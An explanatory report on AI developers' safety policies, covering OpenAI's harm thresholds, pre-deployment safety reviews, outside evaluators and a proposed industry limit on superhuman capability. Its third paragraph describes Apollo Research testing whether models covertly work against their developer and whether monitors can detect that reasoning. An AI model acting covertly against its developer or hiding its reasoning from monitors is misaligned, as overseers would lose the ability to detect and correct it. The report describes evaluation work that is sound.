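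Developers do state some thresholds for the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The definition specifies how bad an outcome has to be, but not how unlikely it must be before the company can go ahead. Anthropic's policy had a similar gap in 2025. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), it called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to "acceptable levels".

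By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. During research, the company relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet. Alignment matters more once people outside research use the model, and the company also relaxes some of the other protections then, so the reviewers need the strongest evidence of alignment at that point. They judge whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee their decisions.

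OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is to examine four claims about subversion, in which a model works covertly against its developer: training did not encourage it, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it inside the company, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for the third claim depends partly on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none if monitors cannot detect the reasoning.

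Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The assessors may explain how any omissions affect their conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

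Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed a limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
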